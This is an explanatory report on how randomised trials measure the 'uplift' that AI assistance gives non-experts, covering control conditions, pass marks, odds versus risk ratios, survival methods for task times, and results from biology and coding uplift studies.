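# Does AI assistance raise non-experts' performance on technical tasks? What controlled studies measure and find

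## What does a controlled study of AI assistance compare?

General-purpose AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write code, analyse data and explain laboratory procedures, and many people now use them for work they never trained for. To find out whether these people do the work better with AI, researchers run controlled studies in which they give some participants a model, withhold it from others, and score everyone on the same task. Economists want to know which jobs AI could open up, and to whom. Biosecurity researchers want to know whether a chatbot could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who run such studies. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and biology was the most common subject.

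In a hypothetical study, one hundred office workers have an afternoon to forecast a shop chain's sales from five years of records, and a grader marks each forecast out of 100. None of the workers knows any statistics, so they are non-experts, meaning people without training or work experience in the task's field, whatever their other skills.

One of them, Ana, would score 60 with a chatbot and 35 without it, so the effect of the chatbot on her score is 25 points. Statisticians call the two scores her potential outcomes and write the effect as Y(1) − Y(0), where 1 stands for access to AI and 0 for no access. But Ana has only one afternoon, so if she gets the chatbot, the researchers see the 60 and never learn the 35. Asking her to repeat the task without AI the next day would not recover the 35, because she would already have the experience of building one forecast.

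Researchers therefore can't measure the effect on Ana, but they can estimate the average effect over all hundred workers. In a randomised controlled trial, they randomly assign 50 people to an AI group, who may use the chatbot, and 50 to a control group, who may not. Because the assignment is random, the groups are similar on average in ability, patience, earlier experience with chatbots, and even traits that nobody thought to measure. The control group's average can then stand in for what the AI group would have scored without AI. If the AI group averages 58 and the control group 41, the estimated effect is 17 points. If the workers had chosen their own groups, the keenest might have chosen the chatbot, and the gap would have reflected their keenness as well as the chatbot's help.

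Chance differences between the groups can still affect the result. If each group has 50 workers and individual scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference is 20 × √(1/50 + 1/50), or 4 points. Chance could easily produce a gap of 3 points but is unlikely to produce one of 17. The gap is also an average, so 17 points could mean that everyone gained 17, or that half the workers gained 40 and the other half lost 6.

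In a real trial close to this example, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (*Task Expansion with Generative AI*, 2026) randomly assigned AI access among 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. Some tasks were deliberately beyond the apprentices' curriculum, and AI access raised productivity on those tasks by 26 to 31 percentage points.

### The word "uplift"

Researchers often call the difference between the groups "uplift", but they disagree about what the word covers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of 33 guidelines for these trials, compares the competing usages. The research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance that comes from AI access. The UK AI Safety Institute uses the word for the help that AI might give bad actors with harmful tasks. Anthropic's usage also focuses on chemical,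 biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but does not define a method. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and has applied it to gains from one model version to the next, which involve no human participants.

The guidelines prefer "treatment effect" because "uplift" presupposes an improvement, and AI assistance can also worsen performance. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe an earlier trial by their organisation, the AI evaluator METR, in which AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down by 20%. Paskov and colleagues call "uplift" a misnomer for the same reason, but keep it because it is the established term in policy circles. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) objects that the concept is too loosely defined to measure. It recommends measuring success at several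 points along a procedure and recording how people use the AI, instead of relying on a single test of whether uplift occurred. This is sound advice under any definition, because a trial can define uplift clearly and still measure the wrong thing.

From here on, uplift means the change in people's performance that access to AI causes. Studies estimate it as the difference in performance between the AI group and the control group. Uplift can be positive, zero or negative, and the term also covers harmless tasks.

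### What the control group may use

Office workers ordinarily have a search engine. If the 50 control workers had to forecast sales with pencil and paper, the 17-point difference would include any gains that a web search alone could have produced. Researchers therefore usually let the control group use the internet. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological safety tests of AI, describes this as common practice.

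*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest example, an eight-week laboratory trial in 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The control group could search the web, watch YouTube, open online textbooks and read discussion forums without posting. Firewalls blocked every known AI tool, including the AI summaries above search results. The AI group had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before random assignment, so that training could not explain a difference between the groups.

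Uplift is always relative to some alternative, so studies with other control conditions answer other questions. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), participants spent three days teaching themselves how language models work. The control group could use books, other people and anything else except language models, while the AI group could use only the free version of ChatGPT. This design tests AI as a replacement for other resources, so it could find no effect even if having both would help a lot. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) has no group without AI. This pilot, in which participants worked on speeding up a program, randomly assigned each of them either a newer model, Fable 5, or an older one, Opus 4.6. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the performance that took eight hours with the older one. That figure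 measures progress between the two models, but not how much either adds to unaided work.

### Four scores and the questions between them

Two more scores help to interpret the 17 points. Suppose that professional data scientists, working without AI, average 78 on the forecasting task, which researchers call the expert baseline. Suppose also that the chatbot, given only the sales records and the instructions, scores 66, which is the model-alone score. Together with the averages for the two groups of office workers, that makes four scores, and comparing each pair helps answer a different question.

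| Comparison | Question | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert with AI and non-expert alone | What does access to AI change? | 58 against 41 |
| Non-expert with AI and specialist | Can access to AI stand in for training? | 58 against 78 |
| Non-expert with AI and model alone | Does the person add to the model's work or lose some of it? | 58 against 66 |
| Non-expert alone and specialist | How much expertise does the task need? | 41 against 78 |
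| Model alone and non-expert alone | Does the model have better work to offer than the person could do? | 66 against 41 |
| Model alone and specialist | Could the model do the specialist's task unaided? | 66 against 78 |

Only the comparison in the top row uses random assignment, because researchers can randomly assign who uses a chatbot but not who has a degree in statistics. Specialists come to a study with their own motives and often work under different time limits, so a gap between them and the AI group reflects differences in both the people and their working conditions.

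Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, collected all four scores, using models from the first half of 2025. On a test of knowledge about human pathogens, non-experts scored 0.104 with only the internet and 0.413 with AI. Experts without AI scored 0.310, though they had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the models alone averaged 0.411. The AI group therefore scored far above the control group and above the experts, but almost the same as the models alone. On a molecular biology test, non-experts with AI scored 0.253, below both the experts (0.325) and the models alone (0.492). A large uplift over the control group therefore doesn't show whether non-experts with AI outperform experts or the models alone.

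Researchers can also choose tasks that the AI does poorly on its own. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a trial with 573 BCG consultants on data science tasks outside their skills. They chose tasks that ChatGPT could not solve independently, so a consultant could not succeed simply by pasting in the question and copying the reply. The AI group, which received both access to ChatGPT and training in it, outscored the control group on three tasks but fell short of expert data scientists. The gain reflects the combined effect of access and training.

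The table and many studies omit a fifth score, that of the specialist with AI. This omission matters for policy because, as the *Principles and Guidelines* point out, many capability thresholds now in use refer to expert-level work without specifying whether the human in the comparison also has AI.

### Why a benchmark score is not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method. Running a model on one is quick and cheap, and it gives the model-alone score, one of the four numbers. Uplift is the difference between two of the others, the scores of people with and without AI assistance. No formula converts a model-alone score into uplift, because uplift also depends on what people ask the model and which of its answers they believe.

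A non-expert may get less out of a model than its benchmark score suggests. Hong and colleagues observe that experts write the benchmark questions in technical vocabulary, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask next or notice that an answer is wrong. In their laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. But a benchmark can also underestimate what people achieve with AI. It usually records one reply to one prompt, and Zhang and colleagues note that people can question several models for hours and refine a plan as they go. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, their AI group scored 0.278, against 0.211 for the best model alone. Because benchmark scores can be too high or too low, there is no standard discount to apply to them.

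Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that a null result sometimes reflects how a tool delivers its help, and that the same help might have worked in another form.

### One condition per person, or both in turn

The forecasting trial has a between-person design, in which each worker stays in one group throughout. In a within-person design, every participant does some tasks with AI and some without, and the researchers compare each person's scores under the two conditions. Differences in ability then largely cancel out, so fewer people can give an equally precise estimate. Zhang and colleagues used both designs. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between the two conditions over two months, in a fixed rather than random order. Another 47, who had science or engineering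 backgrounds and could program, worked in a single condition, typically on one long coding task.

The drawback of the within-person design is that working under one condition can affect performance under the other. Suppose Ana uses the chatbot on Monday and learns from it that sales rise every December. She still knows this when she works without the chatbot on Tuesday, so she scores higher than she would have if she had never used it, and the study understates the uplift. If instead she has come to rely on the chatbot and scores lower than she would have if she had never used it, the study overstates the uplift.

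Wang and Baiocchi formalise this. They divide the effect of assistance at a given moment into an immediate effect, which is the effect on a first-time user, and a habituation effect, which is the gain or loss from repeated use. If a tool raises a new user's score by 10 points but carelessness from repeated use then lowers it by 4, the total effect is 6 points. If researchers randomise each decision separately, a participant's "without AI" decisions come after varying amounts of AI use, which generally biases the estimate of the total effect. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance in their review, only 51 dealt with this problem. They propose giving some people the tool throughout, giving others no tool, and having the rest start or stop using it at staggered times. This design needs many participants, and for a small study that needs only the total effect, they consider the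 plain between-person design more efficient. Their mathematics covers tools that recommend a single decision, but they expect the same concepts to apply to chatbots.

### Keeping the comparison honest

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but researchers can still choose a flattering result at the end, especially when a study has five tasks and several ways of scoring each. Preregistration limits that freedom because the researchers publicly fix the main outcome and the analysis before the results are known. Hong and colleagues registered the completion of three linked tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) as their main outcome. Four of 77 people in the AI group completed all three, compared with five of 76 in the control group. The AI group appeared to do better on cell culture, which could easily have been presented as the main finding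 without preregistration.

Graders can also bias a result if they know which group's work they are marking. In the same trial, participants submitted samples under coded identifiers, and two couriers who had no part in the assessment mixed the samples from both groups before testing. Participants can't be blinded because there is no placebo for a chatbot, so people in the control group know they are working without one. Some may become discouraged, which inflates the apparent uplift, and others may work harder to prove a point, which shrinks it.

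Some participants do not follow their random assignment. Suppose 10 of the 50 workers in the AI group never open the chatbot. The standard analysis, called intention-to-treat, keeps them in, so its 17 points measure the effect of offering access. Excluding the 10 would undermine the comparison, because people who ignore a chatbot may differ from those who use it, and the control group still contains their counterparts. A safer way to estimate the effect of actual use is to divide the 17 points by 0.8, the share of the AI group who used the chatbot, which gives about 21. This assumes that the offer alone did not affect the other 10 and that nobody in the control group used AI. The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend the first figure as the main result and the second as a check.

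Whether a result is statistically significant can depend on whether the analysis includes everyone assigned to a group or only those who met an attendance rule. Among everyone assigned in the trial by Hong and colleagues, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the control group succeeded at cell culture, with a P value of 0.059. A P value is the probability of a gap at least this large if AI made no difference, and researchers conventionally look for one below 0.05. Among the 128 people who met the trial's attendance rule, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, with a P value of 0.025. The second comparison meets the 0.05 threshold, but it selects people by what they did after random assignment, so the first deserves more weight.

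## How are success and improvement measured?

In the forecasting trial, every worker received a mark out of 100. Much technical work has no such mark. For example, a cell culture lives or dies, and a program that crashes halfway through may produce nothing. Researchers then have to decide what to count, and their decision can make the same effect look small or large, or sometimes reverse its direction.

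### Pass or fail

The simplest outcome is whether a participant met a pass mark. Researchers then compare success rates, the share of each group that passed. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, participants passed the cell culture task if they detached and regrew human cells three times in a row, with at least 70% of the cells alive the first time and 85% the second and third times. An automated counter measured the percentage of live cells, which left little room for dispute.

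But pass-or-fail scoring discards everything else about a performance. A participant whose last batch was 84% alive counts the same as one who never thawed the cells. The size of the effect also depends on where the researchers set the pass mark. In the forecasting trial, the AI group averaged 58 and the control group 41, with a standard deviation of 20 in each. If the scores follow a bell curve, three possible pass marks give these results:

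| Pass mark | Control group passing | AI group passing | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 78.8% | 95.1% | 16 points | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| 50 | 32.6% | 65.5% | 33 points | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 75 | 4.5% | 19.8% | 15 points | 4.4 | 5.3 |

Each person's score is the same in every row. AI raises the success rate by a fifth when the pass mark is 25 and more than quadruples it when the pass mark is 75.

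Researchers therefore need to set the pass mark before they can see which group it favours. After their trial ended, Hong and colleagues cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level because the small amounts of DNA they had supplied made the original too demanding. They did this before they knew which samples came from which group, so they could not have picked a mark to suit the result.

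### Differences, ratios and odds

The last three columns of the table are the usual ways to express a gain in success rates. If p₁ is the success rate of the AI group and p₀ that of the control group, then:

- Difference = p₁ − p₀
- Risk ratio = p₁ / p₀
- Odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is often illness or death. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a success rate of 50% means odds of 1, and 80% means odds of 4.

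When AI helps, the odds ratio is always larger than the risk ratio. The two are nearly equal when success is rare in both groups, and the difference grows as success becomes more common. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* gives the example of a drug trial in which 85% of treated patients survive, against 70% on placebo. The risk ratio is 1.2 and the odds ratio is 2.4. A reader who mistook the odds ratio for the risk ratio would conclude that the drug more than doubles the chance of survival, which is impossible because twice 70% is more than 100%.

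The best-known figure on non-experts and AI invites the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues report that non-experts with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on biology tasks than those without it, but they label the accompanying interval, 2.63 to 6.87, as an odds-ratio interval. They put the control group's accuracy at about 5%. To find the accuracy that an odds ratio of 4.16 implies, convert the 5% to odds, multiply, and convert back:

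- Odds without AI: 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053
- Odds with AI: 4.16 × 0.053 = 0.219
- Accuracy with AI: 0.219 / 1.219 = 0.18

Accuracy therefore rises from about 5% to about 18%, in line with the "over 17%" that Zhang and colleagues report. The AI group's accuracy is 3.6 times the control group's, or 13 percentage points higher. If AI had multiplied accuracy by 4.16, the AI group would have reached 21%. The ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27%.

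A single formula combines these steps:

Risk ratio = odds ratio / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × odds ratio)

An odds ratio is hard to interpret without the control group's success rate. If that rate is 50%, an odds ratio of 4.16 corresponds to a success rate of 81% with AI assistance, which is only 1.6 times as high.

The 3.6 is approximate because Zhang and colleagues adjusted their estimate for variability in the data. *Estimating relative risks and risk differences in randomised controlled trials* explains that adjustment changes an odds ratio from a comparison of whole groups to a comparison of people who are alike on the adjusted variables. *Overestimation of Relative Risk and Prevalence Ratio* warns that applying the conversion formula to adjusted figures tends to exaggerate the risk ratio when success is common and base rates vary widely. It can also make the converted interval look too precise.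 An average accuracy of 5% limits the exaggeration, but the control group's scores varied from 5% on one test to 58% on another.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) repeats the 4.16 without its label. A table in the paper lists it as an "accuracy uplift", in the same column as uplift ratios of 2.53 for the model Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. If those are ratios of scores, as the name suggests, the comparable figure is about 3.6, not 4.16.

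Odds ratios remain popular partly because logistic regression, the standard statistical model for pass-or-fail outcomes, produces them directly. They also give the same size of effect whether researchers count successes or failures, because switching between the two just inverts the ratio. The size of the effect in a risk ratio depends on which one is counted. With the pass mark at 25, AI raises the number of passes by a fifth but cuts the number of failures by more than three quarters.

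Neither ratio shows how many people AI helped. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, success at measuring RNA was about 7% in the control group and 10% in the AI group, a risk ratio of 1.58. For cell culture the rates were 55% and 69%, a risk ratio of 1.25. Chance could explain either difference, but taken at face value, AI would add 38 successes per 1,000 people in RNA measurement and 136 in cell culture, even though RNA measurement has the larger ratio. This is why *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline for reporting randomised trials, recommends giving both an absolute and a relative measure. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, earlier reviews found that only 8% to 20% of trials reported both.

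### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that nobody succeeds even with AI, so the study shows no difference however much the AI helped along the way. On one of the coding tasks in the study by Zhang and colleagues, both groups scored zero, so we cannot tell from the scores whether the AI group understood the problem any better than the control group. A ceiling effect occurs when a task is so easy that nearly everyone succeeds without AI.

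A high success rate in the control group also limits how large the risk ratio can be. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, about 78% of the control group passed an exercise in measuring out small volumes of liquid, so the risk ratio could not have exceeded 1.29 even if everyone with AI had passed.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends checking for both effects in a pilot study, though pilots can also mislead. After pilot tests and advice from experts, Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the control group to complete the three main tasks, but under 7% did. They also found on the second day that few participants could pass the liquid-measuring exercise required for moving on. They added an easier standard, allowing errors of 10% instead of 5%, so that participants could reach the later tasks.

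### Why so few people finish a long task

Long procedures tend towards the floor because people must succeed at every stage. Suppose the forecasting job has three stages: cleaning the sales records, building the forecast, and testing it on a year of data held back for the purpose. At each stage, 50% of people succeed without AI and 60% with it. If success at one stage is independent of success at the others, the rates multiply:

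- Without AI: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%
- With AI: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%

A risk ratio of 1.2 at each of three stages becomes 1.73 over the whole job, while the difference in success rates hardly changes, from 10 points at each stage to 9 points overall. But the overall ratio is based on few finishers. With 50 people in each group, about 25 and 30 would pass a single stage, while only about 6 and 11 would complete all three. If two more people in the control group had happened to finish, the observed ratio would fall from 1.8 to 1.4.

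In practice, stages are rarely independent, because a person who works carefully at one stage probably does so at the next. When Hong and colleagues planned their trial, they assumed success rates on the three main tasks of 53%, 58.5% and 42% for the control group, and 58%, 85.5% and 63% for the AI group. If the tasks were independent, 13% of the control group and 31% of the AI group would complete all three. But they also assumed a moderate correlation between success at cell culture and at virus production. This raised the expected completion rates to 18.8% and 40.4%, because the same people tended to succeed at both tasks. It also lowered the ratio between the groups from 2.4 to 2.1.

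Dividing the successes at each stage of a task by everyone originally assigned to the group, as in an intention-to-treat analysis, keeps the comparison between the AI and control groups random. Looking for the stage where AI helps most by comparing only the people who reached each stage can mislead, because those who pass the first stage with AI may differ from those who pass it without. Suppose AI gets ten weaker workers through the data cleaning, and most of them then fail to build a forecast. The AI group's success rate among those who attempted a forecast could fall below the control group's, even if AI made the forecast easier for everyone.

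### Milestones and steps reached

When few people finish a task, researchers can also measure how far the others got. One way is to set a milestone, an easier pass mark partway through. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants had to make two error-free plasmids (small rings of DNA) to pass the DNA assembly task. The milestone required only one plasmid, with up to ten mutations. A milestone still doesn't measure progress before that point, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that theirs came late in the procedures.

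They therefore also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded the furthest step each person reached. For DNA assembly, the scale runs from 0 for no attempt, through requesting materials and requesting the correct ones, up to 7 for two perfect plasmids. These scores only rank progress. Averaging them would treat every step as equal, even though requesting materials may take minutes and perfecting a second plasmid may take weeks.

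Hong and colleagues instead used ordinal regression, which estimates one odds ratio per task for getting past any given step. The method assumes that AI changes the odds by the same factor at every step, so the estimate can be misleading if AI helps people start but not finish. Their data show some sign of this, since the AI group was ahead at all of the 22 steps except the last step of DNA assembly.

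Counting early steps as progress can also reward activity that leads nowhere. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, participants themselves reported when they had started a task, and any request for materials counted as a step, even if the materials were wrong. In DNA assembly, the AI group made its first requests sooner than the control group but asked for the correct materials at a similar rate. The study therefore gives observations of how participants work the same weight as numerical results, partly because they can show how AI changes a novice's reaction to an error.

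How much partial progress matters depends on the study's purpose. An employer might reasonably expect a trainee who completed most of a task to finish it with another month of practice. Someone assessing whether AI could help a novice make a virus should be more cautious about expecting the novice to finish, because the last step may be the one that AI cannot help with.

### Partial credit on written tests

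Scoring a written test involves a similar choice. Suppose a question asks which of six statements, A to F, are true, and the answer is A, C and E. Under all-or-nothing marking, only someone who selects exactly those three gets the point. If Ana selects A and C and a colleague selects B and D, both score zero, although Ana judged five of the six statements correctly and her colleague only one.

Edit distance distinguishes them by counting the selections a person would have to add or remove to reach the correct answer, so a lower number is better. Ana needs to add one, so her distance is 1. Her colleague needs to remove two and add three, for a distance of 5.

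All-or-nothing marking makes lucky guesses rare. With six true-or-false statements, a random guess has a 1 in 64 chance of being fully correct, compared with 1 in 4 on a four-option question. But this marking also magnifies small improvements, as a chain of stages does. If AI raises a person's accuracy on each statement from 70% to 80%, and the statements are independent, the chance of getting all six right rises from 12% to 26%. The score more than doubles, while the average edit distance falls by only a third, from 1.8 to 1.2. A large ratio on such a test may therefore reflect a modest gain in knowledge.

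Edit distance has faults too. Someone who selects nothing on this question gets a distance of 3, the same as the average for random guessing and better than Ana's colleague. Edit distance also counts every error equally, although in a laboratory one wrong instruction could ruin an experiment and another might make no difference. Zhang and colleagues used both methods to score their three tests of this kind. The AI group did better under both, but the apparent size of its advantage depended on the method.

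### Graded quality

Graders can score reports, plans and forecasts against a list of criteria. This captures more than a pass or fail, but work with very different strengths can get the same total. A forecast with clear charts and a faulty formula might score 60, the same as a poorly presented one that is almost correct.

Researchers often divide the gap between the groups by the standard deviation of the scores to compare studies with different marking scales. The result is called Cohen's d, and in the forecasting trial it is 17 / 20 = 0.85. Cohen's d depends on who takes part as well as on the AI. If the workers had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 10, the same 17-point gain would have given 1.7. The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend also reporting the gain in its original units, along with a threshold, chosen in advance, for how large a gain would matter in practice.

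Graders are another source of error, even when they don't know whose work they are marking. The guidelines recommend that researchers check how well graders agree, for instance by requiring an intraclass correlation above 0.70. This statistic estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from the work itself rather than from differences between graders or other noise. But graders who agree may all be too generous to polished or lengthy text. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI access made participants' written notes about 38 words longer and slightly less clear, so a grader who mistook length for substance would have overrated them.

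The groups must also be graded on the same criteria. The instructions for one part of a virology task in that study accidentally omitted a section that accounted for three of the ten grading criteria. Zhang and colleagues graded the human answers on the other seven but the models' answers on all ten, which makes the comparison between people and models on that part less reliable.

### Time taken

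AI can also save time, with or without a loss of quality. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of people repairing security flaws in software with and without a language model, measures how long participants take to submit a repair. Because a bad repair can be quick, the study also compares the share of "fake fixes" in the two conditions. Studies can instead set a required level of quality and measure how long people take to reach it, as METR did in its comparison of two models.

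Measuring speed is harder when some people never finish. Suppose the office workers have four hours. In the control group, 20 of the 50 finish, in two hours on average. With AI, the 20 ablest workers take 1.5 hours, and another 15, who would not have finished without it, take 3.5 hours. Nobody became slower, but the average among finishers rises to 2.36 hours, so AI appears to have slowed people down by 21 minutes.

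Comparing times only on tasks that both groups finished creates a similar distortion. If both groups can complete an easy forecast but only the AI group can complete a hard one, the comparison leaves out the hard forecast, where AI made the most difference. It would also leave out a task that nobody in the AI group finished because the AI misled them.

Survival methods, which medical statisticians developed to study how long patients live, keep people who do not finish in the analysis. If a worker is still busy after four hours, we know only that their finishing time is more than four hours. Statisticians call such a time censored. The restricted mean time is the average time people spend on the task, up to the time limit. If everyone stays to the end, each non-finisher counts as four hours. The control group's restricted mean is (20 × 2 + 30 × 4) / 50 = 3.2 hours, and the AI group's is (20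 × 1.5 + 15 × 3.5 + 15 × 4) / 50 = 2.85 hours. By this measure, AI saves 21 minutes on average.

If some people leave early, researchers can estimate the finishing rate with a Kaplan–Meier curve. Each time someone finishes, the method multiplies the share still unfinished by the fraction of the people then working who did not finish. Take a group of ten:

- After one hour, two of the ten finish, leaving a share of 0.8 unfinished.
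- After two hours, two of the remaining eight finish, leaving 0.8 × 6/8 = 0.6.
- At two and a half hours, one worker leaves to catch a train. The share stays at 0.6, but only five people are still working.
- After three hours, one of those five finishes, leaving 0.6 × 4/5 = 0.48.

Nobody else finishes, so the estimated finishing rate at four hours is 52%. The restricted mean time is the area under the curve of the estimated share not yet finished, which is 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.48 = 2.88 hours.

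The restricted mean is useful when few people finish, because a median time exists only if at least half the group does. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, fewer than half of either group completed DNA assembly, virus production or RNA measurement, so none of these tasks has a median time. For cell culture, the restricted mean was about 33 days with AI and 39 without, out of 53. The gap partly reflects the larger number who finished with AI, so it does not mean that successful participants finished six days sooner. The restricted mean is also subject to the floor effect. For the sequence of three main tasks, it was about 52 of 53 days in both groups, since almost no one had finished by the end.

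The Kaplan–Meier method also assumes that people who leave early would have finished at the same rate as those who stay. That is plausible for someone who leaves to catch a train, but not for someone who gives up because the task is too hard. It is safer to count people who give up as unfinished until the time limit.

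## How much do non-experts gain on problems solved at a computer?

Early trials found little benefit. In 2024, OpenAI randomly assigned 100 people to use the internet alone or the internet plus its model GPT-4, and gave them written tasks about creating a biological threat. Half were biologists with doctorates, and half were students who had taken some biology. On a ten-point scale, students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher for accuracy and 0.41 points higher for completeness than students without it. The differences were larger among the biologists, at 0.88 and 0.82 points, but chance could explain the differences in both groups.

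RAND ran a planning exercise in the same field with a mix of experts, students and novices. Compared with the internet alone, one model slightly lowered their scores and another slightly raised them. Meta gave two hacking exercises of similar difficulty to 62 of its employees, half of whom were new to offensive security. They did the first with only the internet and the second with the internet and Llama 3. Meta found no significant improvement, even though everyone had practiced on the first exercise before using the model.

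The results started to look different in 2025, when Anthropic's in-house trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift on tasks about biological weapons, according to Zhang and colleagues. They object that such trials usually test one model at a time, and that earlier studies were short and sometimes had only eight to ten participants. Their own trial let participants use several models at once and gave them up to 13 hours.

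### Eight tests of biology

The trial was a joint project of the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities. It used eight benchmarks, some public and some private:

| Benchmark | What participants do | Time limit per task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Select every true statement about a problem in virology | 1.5 hours | 60 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Select every true statement about work with human pathogens | 1.5 hours | 40 |
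| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Select every true statement about laboratory techniques | 1.5 hours | 40 |
| LAB-Bench | Choose one answer about research papers, figures, DNA sequences or procedures | 1.5 hours | 28 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer a very hard academic question | 4 hours | 18 |
| World Class Biology | Write short answers to a research question with up to five parts | 6 hours | 20 |
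| ABC-Bench | Write code to solve a biology problem | 5 hours | 3 |
| Long-Form Virology | Work through a virology design problem in six parts | 13 hours | 1 |

The ten participants from outside science and engineering took the first six tests. They had studied subjects such as English, film, communications and psychology, though one was working towards a degree in computer science. The 47 participants who could program took the last two tests.

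The AI group could choose among models including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the most messages, a third of the total. Participants could also request one report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports, and they used it on 37.5% of tasks. The control group could use the web but had to switch Google to a view without AI summaries. Every 30 minutes, people in both groups wrote down their best answer so far and their confidence in it.

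On four of the tasks, the average scores were:

| Task | Control group | AI group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 23 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 31 points | 4.0 |
| ABC-Bench, gene-fragment task | 0.167 | 0.778 | 61 points | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | −5 points | 0.9 |

The AI group also did better on the other four written tests and on an ABC-Bench task that involved controlling a simulated laboratory robot. In all, it was ahead on seven of the eight benchmarks. Combined accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, but results on individual benchmarks ranged from a small loss to a gain of 61 points.

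The ratios for the two multiple-answer tests are large partly because the control group had so few correct answers. Questions have four to ten statements and are marked all-or-nothing, so blind guessing succeeds between 0.1% and 6% of the time. A score of 0.051 is therefore not far above guesswork. The difference in points is more informative. With AI, people got about one more virology question right in every four or five they tried. They still got most of them wrong, but trained experts without AI scored only 0.222 on the same test.

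The gap also tended to grow during a session. On most benchmarks, the AI group's scores kept rising from one half-hour to the next, while the control group's hardly changed. Participants' comments suggest that a lack of background knowledge slowed the control group. One person without AI had to watch an entire video course to understand the algorithm in a coding problem. Another, working on a virology question, said they had to "dive in" and sift through articles without any background knowledge.

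Access to AI improved participants' scores, but it is unclear how. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gain came mainly from correcting errors, more than from explanations or finding information. They had a language model label participants' notes, and estimate that AI access raised the share of responses containing a major correction by 37 percentage points. That estimate is hard to believe, because in the same data only 17% of participants with AI and 10% of those without it ever wrote a note that got this label. The estimate's 95% interval is also wide, from 6 to 67 points. Participants most often named conceptual explanations as the most useful help, and only 12% named error detection.

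### When everyone has the right paper

Long-Form Virology is the exception in the table. The control group scored 5 points higher overall, a gap well within what chance could produce. Before starting, both groups had two hours to read the published paper that the problem was based on. They then scored about the same on the first of the six parts. The AI group was ahead on the fourth, and the control group on the second, third and fifth.

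Zhang and colleagues think the result differed because of the paper participants were given. In the other tasks, people had to find the relevant research before they could use it, and almost all participants with AI (93.5%) used the AI for research. In this task, someone had already found the research for them. One control participant similarly noted that a model was less necessary for this task because there was little information to retrieve or summarise.

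If this is right, much of the uplift in the table would come from finding and digesting the right source, and people who already have a good manual would gain much less than people who have to search for one. This would apply outside virology too, so a company that gives new staff thorough documentation would probably see smaller gains than those on the Virology Capabilities Test.

But nobody attempted the problem without the paper, so the explanation is a guess made after seeing the result. Long-Form Virology also differs from the other tasks in its length, its linked parts and its faulty instructions. Scale AI notes in its summary of the trial that the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks. That fits the five-hour gene-fragment task, but the longest task shows no gain. Researchers could test the explanation in a small extra experiment by randomly giving the paper to half of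 the AI group and half of the control group, then checking whether AI helps only the people who didn't get it.

### Ten people and 206 questions

The programmers were randomly assigned to the AI or control group, but the ten people who took the written tests alternated between the two conditions from one task to the next. Alternating spreads practice evenly, so whatever people learn over two months benefits both conditions about equally. But it can also line up with a person's daily schedule. Someone who completes two tasks a day would have AI every morning and no AI every afternoon, or the reverse, and the comparison would partly measure tiredness. Tossing a coin before each pair of tasks to decide which one gets AI would have kept practice balanced and removed this risk.

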